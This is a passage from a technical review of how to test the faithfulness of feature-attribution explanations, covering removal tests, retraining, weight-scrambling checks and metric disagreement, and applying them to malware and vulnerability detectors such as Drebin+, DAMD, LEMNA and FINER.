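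The Shapley values rank the features *s*, *p*, *l*, and this order produces the largest average drop, 0.85. The formula of Samek and colleagues also includes the untouched input in the average, where the drop is zero. Using it would multiply every figure in the table by three quarters and leave their order the same.

The last row, random removal, is the comparison that published results most need. Removing the features in random order gives an average drop of 0.70 for an app that scored only 0.90 to begin with, so a drop that large does not by itself show that an explanation is faithful. Random removal does well here because the detector's largest contribution needs both *s* and *p*, and four of the six orders remove one of them first.

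Petsiuk and colleagues instead use the area under the curve of scores, so a low value is good. They pair this deletion test with an insertion test, which starts from an uninformative input and restores features in order of relevance. This should make the score rise quickly. If the toy starts as the empty app, restoring *s*, *p* and *l* in turn gives scores of 0.25, 0.95 and 0.90. These average 0.70, compared with 0.48 for a random order. For security detectors, Warnecke and colleagues use descriptive accuracy, which is the score of the original class after the top *k* features have been removed. This is one point on a deletion curve, so a low value is good despite the name. They removed a feature of an app by setting it to zero, and a bytecode instruction by replacing it with one that does nothing.

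Some explanations select a set of features *R* without giving each one a number. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, introduced two measures for such selections:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*R* alone)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. If *R* contains only *s*, the toy example gives a comprehensiveness of 0.80 and a sufficiency of 0.65. Removing *s* changes the verdict, but *s* alone does not produce it. If *R* contains *s* and *p*, comprehensiveness is 0.90 and sufficiency is −0.05, which is negative because the pair alone scores slightly higher than the whole app. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) warns that both scores can be inflated, even for random explanations.

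Two further measures use the size of the attributions as well as their order. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined faithfulness correlation. It takes random subsets *S* of a fixed size, sets the features in each one to a reference value, and computes

corr*ₛ* ( Σ*ᵢ*∈*ₛ* *rᵢ* , *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*) )

A value near 1 means that subsets with more relevance also cause larger drops. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change the attributions predict and the change that occurs, so zero is perfect.

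The subset size used in faithfulness correlation can change which method scores higher. When we remove one feature at a time from the toy example, the occlusion values correlate perfectly with the drops in output, because they are those drops, and the Shapley values reach 0.998. When we remove two at a time, the Shapley values score 0.972 and the occlusion values 0.955. Real inputs have far too many subsets to try them all, and Bhatt and colleagues concede that a sample may give an inaccurate estimate. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) samples 100 subsets, each containing 7,526 of the roughly 150,000 values in an image.

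### Controls that ignore the detector

A random order is the simplest detector-blind control, meaning a ranking made without consulting the detector. Any explanation meant to describe the detector should beat it, but some don't. Samek and colleagues tested gradient maps on a network trained to recognise scenes in the MIT Places image collection. The maps beat a random order on test images from that collection, at least in the first steps, but did worse than random on images from another collection, SUN397. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion-test scores on one network of 0.546 for RISE, 0.233 for a random map and only 0.154 for occlusion. Comparing occlusion only with other explanation methods would have shown that it was weak, but not that it was worse than random.

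A control can also follow the content of the input while still ignoring the detector. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used both a random ranking and a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that marks the edges in a picture. For a face-forgery detector, a box over the centre of the face could serve the same purpose. For a malware detector, one could rank an app's permissions by how often they occur in malicious apps generally. If an explanation does no better than that ranking, it may contain nothing beyond common knowledge about malware. The control should also alter the input in pieces of the same size as the explanation's, because scattered pixels and one solid patch disturb an image differently.

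*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, likewise compares deletion and insertion curves with a random ordering. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) gives an example of a full report. Across 30 sales series, removing inputs in order of attribution changed the forecast faster than removing them at random, with a mean gap of 0.217 (*p* < 0.001). Because SHAP used a random background sample, the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds, and the gap stayed between 0.216 and 0.263.

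### How a removal test can mislead

Even a clear gap over the random baseline needs careful interpretation, because the detector was never trained on inputs with parts removed. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image, and an image network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it. A detector's score may therefore fall because the input no longer resembles its training data rather than because evidence was removed.

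*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) explains why this undermines the test. A network's response to inputs unlike its training data can depend on accidents of training, such as its random initial weights, so two equally good detectors might respond differently when the same features are removed. The problem also affects graphs, the form in which some malware detectors receive programs. *GInX-Eval* (2023) examined networks that classify molecules represented as graphs and found that the fragments highlighted in a toxic molecule could look more like non-toxic molecules to the network. In network traffic, removing features can also produce records that break protocol rules.

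The result also depends on what replaces the removed features. Petsiuk and colleagues filled removed regions with a constant colour for deletion but started insertion from a blurred picture, because an oval patch of pixels restored to a plain canvas might look like a balloon. In the toy example, changing the replacement values reverses a ranking. When removed features are set to zero, the order *p*, *s*, *l* slightly beats *s*, *l*, *p*, by 0.82 to 0.80. If they instead take their values from an ordinary app that has an icon and reads the phone's ID, removing *p* or *l* changes nothing, and *s*, *l*, *p* wins by 0.80 to 0.53.

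A method also gains an unfair advantage if it uses the same replacement as the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method that measures the effect of zeroing each feature should in theory set the upper limit on a test that also zeroes features. For a similar reason, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* fills removed pixels with the average colour of the dataset, since Integrated Gradients often uses black as its reference. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which designs explanations to score well on insertion and deletion, evaluates them with two replacements. If the best-scoring explanation changes with the replacement, the test has not established which explanation is more faithful.

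Sometimes the score barely changes even though the right features have been removed. If two features are redundant, removing one has no effect, so a correct ranking can look wrong at the first step. Converting the raw score into a probability can also hide changes. When the raw score falls from 12 to 8, a third of the evidence has gone, but the usual conversion lowers the probability only from 0.99999 to 0.9997. Measuring the raw score avoids this second problem but not the first. Tests that count only changed verdicts are even less sensitive, because they show no change until the score crosses the threshold.

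For forged media, the effect of removing evidence is especially hard to separate from the effect of damaging the image. Suppose a detector classifies a photograph as genuine, and pasting grey squares over the highlighted areas lowers its "genuine" score. The score may have dropped only because the squares look like tampering, so an unfaithful map can pass the test. If the detector classifies a photograph as fake, covering the real traces of forgery should lower its "fake" score, but the squares may push it back up, so a faithful map can fail. Pasting squares of the same size in random places shows how much of the change comes from the damage alone.

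### Retraining and better filling-in

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining to deal with unfamiliar inputs. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with the average colour in every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If accuracy drops, the removed pixels contained information that the rest of the image could not supply. They ran the test on three image collections, removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each setting.

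Three common methods did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal and no better than the edge filter: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of gradients that discards negative signals during backpropagation). All three had appeared to work when the network was not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy copies of a map, clearly beat both the random ranking and the edge filter.

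These results are limited evidence about faithfulness because they come from a new network, not the detector being explained. If a speech detector relied on the telltale silences in ASVspoof 2019, a faithful explanation would highlight them. But a detector retrained on recordings without them might learn other cues and do nearly as well, which would make the explanation look wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed, and recommend testing several levels of removal. This helps detect redundancy but does not show which of the redundant features the original detector used.

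Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and tested a ranking that put the other 12 first. Removing these 12 quickly reduced the accuracy of a linear model that was not retrained, but with retraining, accuracy held until informative features were removed. They conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded the worst possible ranking. However, all 16 features share a source of noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 to cancel that noise out of the other four, so the trained model did depend on them. Retraining correctly identified which features were informative about the label, but a faithfulness test is supposed to identify which features the finished model used.

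Retraining can also let the new network learn from clues created by removing the pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels may reveal the label. For instance, if a map traces the outline of a face, the hole still has the shape of a face. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test has a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. The test also takes a lot of work, as Hooker and colleagues had to create 540 modified datasets. An outside auditor without the training data cannot run it.

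Some tests leave the detector unchanged and fill in the removed parts of the input more naturally. ROAD, for example, replaces each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that it has the same bias towards blurry maps. A generative model can produce a more convincing replacement, but a forgery detector may pick up the faint traces this leaves across the frame, even if the result looks natural to a person.

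*F-Fidelity* (2024) describes another repair, which caps how much of the input is removed and randomly samples which elements to remove, so the altered input stays closer to the original. The cap weakens the signal, especially when the evidence is redundant. A developer could also train the detector on inputs with random gaps, so that altered inputs resemble its training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem* observes that a model with a different training distribution is a different model. This option therefore suits a detector still under development, but it can't validate an explanation of a decision that an existing detector has already made.

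### Randomising the detector's weights

A trained detector's weights contain what it has learned, so scrambling them should change its explanations. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing each new saliency map with the original. They also scrambled single layers while leaving the rest intact. In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. That network reached over 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than chance on new images. Its explanations should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

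Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but maps from Guided Backprop, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed however much of the network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a network nor training data. Such a map would outline the objects in a picture equally well for a network that had learned nothing, yet an examiner could find it convincing because of those outlines.

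For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers, provided they kept the signs of the values when comparing the maps. When they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the reference, so the shape of the input remains visible whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues found the effect particularly strong for pictures with mostly black backgrounds.

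Security data can exaggerate this effect. An Android app may have only a few dozen of the thousands of features in Drebin+. With an all-zero reference, Integrated Gradients assigns zero to every absent feature, whatever the detector's weights. A comparison across all features would therefore show high agreement between the attributions for the trained detector and those for a random one. The comparison should include only the features that the app has and keep the signs of their attributions.

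Passing the weight-scrambling test shows that an explanation depends on the detector's weights, but not that it describes their effect correctly. Gradients passed this test but did worse than a random ranking in the retraining test. A failure is more informative, because a map that stays the same when the detector changes cannot explain that detector. Anyone who has the weights can run the test with little compute, since scrambling them requires no training.

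### Sparsity, completeness and stability

Warnecke and colleagues add criteria that a faithful explanation may still fail. One is sparsity, which matters because an analyst can't examine thousands of features. They scale the relevance values to lie between −1 and 1 and compute the mass around zero, MAZ(*r*), which is the share of features with a value between −*r* and *r*. If the curve rises steeply near *r* = 0, most features have almost no relevance and the analyst has only a few to read. Bhatt and colleagues instead use entropy, which is zero when one feature has all the relevance and highest when every feature has the same amount. For the toy's Shapley values it is 0.86, out of a possible 1.10. Neither measure tests whether the relevance values match the detector's behavior, so a map that wrongly gives all the relevance to the launcher icon still counts as perfectly sparse.

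Warnecke and colleagues call an explanation method complete if it can produce a meaningful explanation for every possible input. SHAP was incomplete in this sense when it returned only zeros for the benign app. Such failures matter in security because attackers choose some of the inputs. In work on Integrated Gradients, completeness instead means that the attributions add up to the difference between the detector's scores for the input and the baseline.

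Stability concerns whether repeated runs agree. Warnecke and colleagues compare the sets *Tᵢ* and *Tⱼ* of the *k* most relevant features from two runs on the same input:

IS(*i*, *j*) = |*Tᵢ* ∩ *Tⱼ*| / *k*

A value of 1 means the two lists contain the same features, possibly in a different order. The usual *k* is 10, the number of features an expert might realistically inspect. Chance agreement depends on the size of the input. Two random lists of ten from the 135 features of Mimicus+ would overlap by 0.07 on average, so even 0.4 is more agreement than chance would produce, although an analyst who ran the method twice would still get mostly different features.

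Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP always score 1 because they involve no random sampling. This score doesn't measure whether a small change to the input would alter their explanations. Bhatt and colleagues measure that sensitivity by taking nearby inputs that receive the same prediction and recording the largest change in the explanation. Low sensitivity is usually desirable, but an uninformative explanation that is the same for every input would have zero sensitivity, and a detector that responds abruptly to changes in its input may need an explanation that changes abruptly too. An attacker can also alter an explanation without changing the verdict, so Warnecke and colleagues treat robustness to attack as a separate criterion.

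### Why the metrics disagree

Faithfulness metrics often rank explanations differently, even for the same detector and inputs. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared methods on a large collection of photographs. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, compared with 0.28 for LRP. But LRP beat RISE on deletion, with 0.014 against 0.044 (lower is better). *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such reversals to the shape of the maps. Sharp maps do better on deletion because they highlight the few points whose removal does the most damage, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore more of the supporting detail a network needs to recognise an object. The paper favours deletion because it starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one.

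In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that the underlying cause of much of the disagreement is that the metrics test different claims. They sorted eight metrics into three groups. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether the attributions predict or track changes in the score. Comprehensiveness and AOPC test whether the verdict depends on the highlighted features. Sufficiency and insertion test whether those features are enough to support the verdict. A reader can't tell from an attribution alone which of these claims it is meant to support.

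In the toy example, whether Shapley or occlusion values are more faithful depends on how many features are removed. Removing *s* alone lowers the score by 0.80, but its Shapley value predicts a drop of only 0.50. Infidelity measured on single removals is therefore 0.06 for the Shapley values and zero for occlusion. When all three features are removed together, the Shapley values correctly predict the drop of 0.85, while the occlusion values predict 1.45.

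Shanklin and colleagues also constructed a detector with four features for which three metrics each choose a different winner. The full input scores 20. Removing one feature at a time costs 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They compared three explanations and used the two highest-ranked features of each to compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

| Attributions to features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
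|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation correctly gives the effect of removing each feature on its own. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so they are a poor choice for anyone who wants the evidence that produces the verdict. Features 3 and 4 look unimportant when removed one at a time, yet removing both takes away 19 of the 20 points. The disagreement comes from features that act together, as SMS and the phone's ID do in the toy example. It does not come from erratic behaviour, because adding a feature never lowers this detector's score.

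On this view, the metric should depend on what someone will do with the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues illustrate this with the reasons that American lenders must give when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Late payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent enquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would help the applicant most, because it would remove all 4 points.

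An examiner who claims that a photograph would not have been classified as fake without a certain region needs to test comprehensiveness. To claim that the region alone is enough for the verdict, the examiner needs to test sufficiency. An analyst might compare the attributions of two suspicious permissions to decide which to investigate first. This treats the attributions as predictions of how much the detector's score would change if each permission were removed, so the analyst should check infidelity for those removals.

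Tests of the same claim can still disagree for other reasons. For example, two tests of comprehensiveness can conflict because one blurs the region and the other blacks it out. Shanklin and colleagues treat some such differences as errors in measuring an agreed quantity, but accept that the choice of replacement can also be part of the claim. "Without this region" might mean without its fine texture or without the whole face, and a detector can respond quite differently to each.

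## Explaining malware detectors

In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) introduced what they believed was the first explanation method designed for security classifiers. The leading black-box method at the time was LIME, which fits one linear model to a detector's scores on perturbations of an input. Guo, Mu and colleagues argued that security data violate two of LIME's assumptions. LIME weights each feature separately, but the meaning of a byte of program code depends on the bytes around it. LIME also assumes that a linear model can fit the detector's scores on close perturbations, but those scores can change too unevenly for that. Explanations of code also need to be more precise than explanations of photographs, where a slightly misplaced highlight does little harm, because one wrongly highlighted byte can lead an analyst to misread the code.

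### LEMNA's mixture of linear models

LEMNA fits several linear models at once:

*y* = Σₖ πₖ (βₖ · *x* + εₖ)

Here *x* is a perturbation and *y* is the detector's score for it. Each of the *K* linear models has its own coefficients βₖ, weight πₖ and random error εₖ. The fitting procedure assigns each perturbation to one of the models, refits each model to the perturbations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the fit converges. LEMNA then picks the linear model that best approximates the detector near the original input. The features with the largest coefficients in that model are the explanation.

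A constraint called fused lasso keeps neighbouring features together:

Σⱼ |βₖ,ⱼ − βₖ,ⱼ₋₁| ≤ *S*

The sum adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring coefficients. If four successive bytes have coefficients of 0.9, 0, 0.9 and 0, the sum is 2.7, but if all four have 0.45, it is zero. A small *S* therefore favours runs of bytes over isolated ones, which suits code but not a list of document properties whose order is arbitrary. Guo and colleagues therefore set *S* to 0.0001 for code and to 10,000 for PDF documents, which is high enough to effectively remove the constraint.

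LEMNA was tested on two kinds of network. One finds where each function starts in compiled code, which is a step in reverse engineering, and the other classifies PDF documents as malicious or benign from 135 features. The first test measured how closely LEMNA's fitted mixture of linear models reproduced the detector's scores. On the PDF documents, the root mean square error was 0.026 for LEMNA and 0.118 for LIME. This is weaker evidence for LEMNA's explanations than it appears, because the error describes the whole mixture, while each explanation comes from only one of its linear models.

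In three further tests, Guo and colleagues removed the selected features from the input, transplanted them into an input of the opposite class, or kept them and randomized the rest. Transplanting LEMNA's top five features changed the detector's classification in 75% of the PDF test cases. LIME did no better on these documents than selecting features at random, which the researchers attributed to the sparse inputs making the detector's scores change abruptly. They used only LIME and random selection as baselines, although they mention that SHAP was very slow and did worse than LIME.

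They also used the explanations to repair the PDF detector. For each misclassified document, they made 6 or 15 copies, gave random values to the five features that, according to LEMNA, caused the error, and retrained the network with the copies included. On 3,000 test documents, the number of missed malicious files fell from 28 to 10 and the number of false alarms from 13 to 5. Crediting LEMNA with the improvement would require a comparison with retraining on copies in which five randomly chosen features were changed.

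### Six methods on four detectors

Warnecke and colleagues made the first broad comparison a year later. They applied three white-box methods (gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP) and three black-box methods (LIME, SHAP and LEMNA) to three malware detectors (Drebin+, Mimicus+ and DAMD) and to VulDeePecker, which finds vulnerabilities in source code. In the removal test, they deleted features from the top of each ranking and measured the area under the curve of the remaining score, so a smaller area is better. The last column of the table gives the average share of top features shared by two runs on the same input.

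| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average area | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.35 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 | 1.00 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 | 0.29 |
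| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.28 |

Much of the lead of Integrated Gradients and LRP over LIME comes from the results on DAMD, the detector that reads raw Android bytecode. Removing the instructions that LIME, SHAP or LEMNA ranked highest hardly lowered DAMD's score. On VulDeePecker, whose inputs have only 50 tokens (words and symbols of code), LIME did as well as Integrated Gradients.

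The black-box methods failed on DAMD partly because of their settings. LIME and LEMNA used 500 perturbations for every detector, but a DAMD input can contain half a million instructions, and 500 scores cannot determine half a million coefficients. Two LIME runs on the same app shared on average only 2 of their top 50 instructions, and two SHAP runs shared fewer than one. More perturbations or larger units might have produced better explanations, but the former would have required more computation and the latter would have given less detail.

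The two experiments contradict each other on whether LEMNA improves on LIME. Both included a PDF detector with the same 135 features, yet LIME did no better than chance in one and clearly beat LEMNA in the other, by 0.257 to 0.405. The implementations differed; for example, Guo and colleagues used six linear models in the mixture, while Warnecke and colleagues used three. Dividing 500 perturbations among six models leaves about 83 for each, fewer than the 135 coefficients each has to estimate, so LEMNA's results on this task may be fragile. The later comparison deserves more weight because Warnecke and colleagues had not invented any of the six methods they tested.

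LEMNA also highlighted far too many instructions. For one malicious app, LRP gave 14 instructions a relevance above 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, while LEMNA did so for 2,048. Fused lasso makes this likely. Warnecke and colleagues set *S* to 0.001 for bytecode, and if the differences between neighbouring coefficients add up to no more than 0.001, no two coefficients in the same linear model can differ by more than that. LEMNA took about an hour to explain the largest DAMD input.

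Black-box methods had particular trouble with benign apps. In the Drebin data, 97% of the malicious apps produced enough opposite-class perturbations, compared with 31% of the benign ones. The paper's appendix also gives 24.2% and 32.6% for the benign apps, but by all three figures, most of them fall short. For DAMD's benign apps, the appendix gives 5.9% and 2.8%.

Warnecke and colleagues rated all six methods as weak against deliberate manipulation, but they based this on earlier attacks and did not run any attacks themselves. Some of those earlier attacks make tiny changes to an image, which is harder to do with malware. An attacker can only switch a Drebin+ feature on or off, and small arbitrary changes to bytecode will probably break the program.

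The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Its networks had four to six layers, and DAMD's training and test data came from only 2,123 apps. The comparison also lacked the random ranking that Guo and colleagues had included, so it shows which methods did better than others but not how much better than chance any of them did.

### Explanations in functions instead of instructions

Even a faithful list of instructions may not be much use to an analyst. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes an app with 28,245 bytecode instructions, in which LIME highlighted ten that were scattered through the code. No single instruction is malicious on its own, and analysts usually work with functions, the named or numbered blocks of code that each perform one task.

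FINER therefore uses an existing reverse-engineering tool to find where each function begins and ends. Black-box methods then remove whole functions instead of single instructions. White-box methods still compute a value for every instruction, and FINER adds up the absolute values within each function. FINER removes a function from the detector's input by replacing it with material from benign programs.

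A simpler approach is to run a white-box method as usual and pick the functions with the most highlighted instructions. He and colleagues tried this, and masking the chosen functions lowered the score by 55% less than masking FINER's choice on DAMD, and by 31% less on DR-VGG, a detector of Windows malware. On average, the two approaches had fewer than half of their chosen functions in common. But adding up absolute values gives a function whose instructions contribute +0.3 and −0.3 a value of 0.6, although its net contribution is zero, and it can rank a long function highly just because it has many instructions.

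Grouping makes the black-box methods much more practical. LIME's running time fell by 90% on DAMD and 94% on DR-VGG. The Shapley calculation ran out of memory on individual instructions but could finish on functions.

He and colleagues also repeated much of the earlier comparison. They used a newer DAMD dataset of 17,549 apps because they considered the original too small and too old. They also replaced LRP with DeepLIFT, a related method that takes the difference between the detector's outputs for the input and for a reference, and distributes it across the input's features. The table shows how far the score fell after they masked the top 25 functions, or the top 10 tokens for VulDeePecker. Here a larger drop is better.

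| Method | DAMD | DR-VGG | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1298 | 0.1025 | 0.3945 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.1176 | 0.0858 | 0.5497 |
| Gradients | 0.0985 | 0.0770 | 0.3553 |
| LIME | 0.1188 | 0.0729 | 0.3446 |
| Shapley values | 0.1188 | 0.0626 | 0.4856 |
| LEMNA | 0.0917 | 0.0775 | 0.2484 |

Integrated Gradients again came first on both malware detectors, which supports the earlier recommendation. SHAP had come last in the earlier experiment, but with functions as units and a different algorithm for the Shapley values, it tied with LIME on DAMD and came second on VulDeePecker. Its earlier result was therefore at least partly due to how the researchers had applied it.

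All the score drops for the two malware detectors are small. Masking the best 25 functions lowered DAMD's score by only 0.13 on average, although some of these apps have around 10,000 functions. It is hard to say whether 0.13 is impressive without knowing the drop for 25 random functions. On DR-VGG, masking more of the highlighted functions sometimes raised the malware score. He et al. concluded that the detector relied mostly on quirks of its data. The score may also have risen because a malicious program with patches of benign material looks unlike anything in the training data.

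FINER has two more components that raise the score drop. One combines several explanation methods, giving more weight to those whose top functions cause larger drops. The other fine-tunes the detector to classify malware as benign once the highlighted functions are removed. With both, the drop rose to 0.178 on DAMD and 0.208 on DR-VGG. These larger drops are harder to interpret because the researchers had tuned the explanation and the detector for almost the same quantity that they then measured. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 0.983 to 0.984 on DAMD and from 0.888 to 0.904 on DR-VGG. But the fine-tuned network is a new detector, so its explanations do not apply to the original detector's classifications.

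A separate test avoids this circularity. Security experts had marked the malicious functions in 13 components of three Windows malware samples, and He and colleagues measured how highly each method ranked them. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious function ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. FINER's AUC was on average 44% higher than that of Integrated Gradients on the original detector, and 18% higher than that of DeepReflect, a tool that looks for unusual code. In one component, where 6 of 804 functions were malicious, FINER's AUC was 0.84 and that of Integrated Gradients was 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

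This is good evidence that FINER can direct an analyst to the right code, at least in these three samples. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a detector may recognise malware by features unrelated to the malicious functions. An accurate explanation of such a detector would score badly on this test.

### Detectors that use program graphs

Some newer detectors take as input a program's control-flow graph, which has an edge from each block of instructions to every block that can follow it. A graph neural network starts with a numerical description of each block and repeatedly updates it with information from the neighbouring blocks. It then combines the descriptions into a single one, which it uses to classify the program. An explanation of the verdict is usually a subgraph, a selection of blocks and the edges between them.

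GNNExplainer, a widely used method, looks for edges that are enough to preserve the verdict. It assigns an adjustable number to every edge and minimises

−log *P*(*y* | *A* ⊙ σ(*M*), *X*)

Here *y* is the verdict, *A* records which edges exist, *X* contains the block descriptions, and *M* contains the adjustable numbers, which σ converts to values between 0 and 1. The edges with the highest values form the explanation. During the search an edge can have a value of 0.4, although in a real program one block either can or cannot lead to another. GNNExplainer repeats the search for every program, whereas PGExplainer trains a network once to produce such values for many programs. SubgraphX searches through candidate subgraphs and scores them with Shapley values.

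*Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) describes CFGExplainer as the first method for explaining malware detectors that use control-flow graphs. CFGExplainer trains two small networks on the detector's verdicts and its descriptions of the graph's code blocks to give each block an importance score. It then uses the scores to prune the graph to its most important part. An analyst can read the remaining blocks as code, which is easier than interpreting a list of edges. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that CFGExplainer's developers compared it with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX.

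In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025), Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues compared five explanation methods on a detector trained with 2,146 malicious and 510 benign programs. They kept between 5% and 95% of the edges and measured the detector's accuracy on what was left. The three general-purpose methods (Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and plain gradients) did best, followed by the two designed for graphs, PGExplainer and then GNNExplainer.

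How the subgraph was assembled affected these scores considerably. Taking the highest-ranked edges often produces disconnected fragments, but the detector was trained on connected graphs. The researchers' alternative starts with the highest-ranked edge and repeatedly adds the highest-ranked remaining edge that touches the part already selected. For GNNExplainer, this nearly doubled the accuracy whenever the subgraph kept less than 90% of the edges. Since the edge rankings were the same in both cases, the improvement must come from giving the detector a graph more like those it was trained on. A useful control would be a connected subgraph of the same size, grown from randomly chosen edges.

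The high rank of Guided Backprop also calls for caution because the method failed Adebayo and colleagues' weight-scrambling test on photographs. Explanations of a graph detector need the same test before anyone relies on them. The dataset further complicates the results because about 81% of its programs are malicious. A detector that called every subgraph malicious would be right about 81% of the time on a test set with that mix. Separate results for malicious and benign programs would remove this ambiguity.

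Shokouhinejad and colleagues tested stability by randomly removing a few blocks or edges, keeping only changes that left the verdict the same. They measured how much the explanation's faithfulness scores varied, and the variation was fairly small for the best methods. But two explanations with similar scores can highlight different code. An analyst needs to compare the highlighted blocks themselves to know whether a small change to the program would change which ones are highlighted.

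Their own method, RankFusion, merges the edge rankings from Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. If the two ranks for an edge are far apart, it uses the rank from the method that scored better in the accuracy test. The merged ranking was only slightly more accurate than Integrated Gradients alone, and it requires running both methods.

Explanations of a detector that combines several networks need to account for each network's influence on the verdict. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) describes a detector with six networks and a router that selects some of them for each program. Its explanations weight each network's attribution by the importance the router gave that network. Otherwise, an explanation could highlight code that mattered only to a network with little influence.

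### What explanations revealed about the detectors

For developers, the most useful result of this work may be what it revealed about their training data. Integrated Gradients showed that Mimicus+, the PDF detector, relied heavily on two features that count JavaScript elements. Warnecke and colleagues then counted how often the top features occurred in each class:

| Feature of the document | Benign | Malicious |
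|---|---|---|
| JavaScript present | 6.0% | 88.0% |
| Automatic actions present | 16.4% | 73.8% |
| Fonts present | 98.4% | 20.8% |
| Title present | 68.6% | 4.8% |

JavaScript is a reasonable warning sign, since attackers often use it in malicious PDFs. But in this dataset, which has equal numbers of benign and malicious files, a rule that flagged every document with JavaScript would be right 91% of the time, so the network's 99.4% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. If only one document in a hundred were malicious, as might be true of an ordinary inbox, about 87% of the documents flagged by the JavaScript rule would be harmless. Warnecke and colleagues point out that attackers could evade Mimicus+ by avoiding or disguising JavaScript. Adding fonts and a title to a malicious document would probably also help them evade it.

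Other influential features, such as the number of page boxes in US letter size, had no clear connection with security. Deleting the top 25 features brought the detector's score down completely, so the rankings seem to reflect what the network used. The rankings are therefore a good starting point for cleaning the dataset.

Some explanations matched known attacks. Drebin+ gave weight to the permission to send text messages, which fits FakeInstaller, an Android malware family that secretly sends messages to premium-rate numbers. For DAMD, Integrated Gradients and LRP highlighted the same sequence of instructions in every sample of the GoldDream family. The sequence lies in a function that intercepts text messages and phone calls and saves them to files, which the malware later sends to an outside server. The network had evidently learned a pattern from the malicious code itself, but because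 the pattern is identical in every sample, it might not help the network recognise a rewritten version.

The VulDeePecker explanations were harder to interpret. In some code with a memory error, Integrated Gradients highlighted the instruction that fills a block of memory, while LIME highlighted the one that copies it and counted the filling instruction as evidence against an error. An analyst would see from the two buffer sizes, 50 and 100 characters, that the copy does not fit. But the network receives placeholders instead of these numbers, so it cannot have compared them, even if the highlights suggest that it did.

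### Features an analyst can use

An explanation can only refer to features that the detector receives. Drebin+ and Mimicus+ use features that people chose by hand, so their explanations are easy to read but contain only patterns that experts already knew to look for. Explanations of detectors that use raw code can reveal new patterns, but they need to be grouped into functions or blocks. Manthena and colleagues found that most work on explaining malware detection concerns Android, so a team that protects Windows or Linux machines should run its own faithfulness tests before adopting a method.

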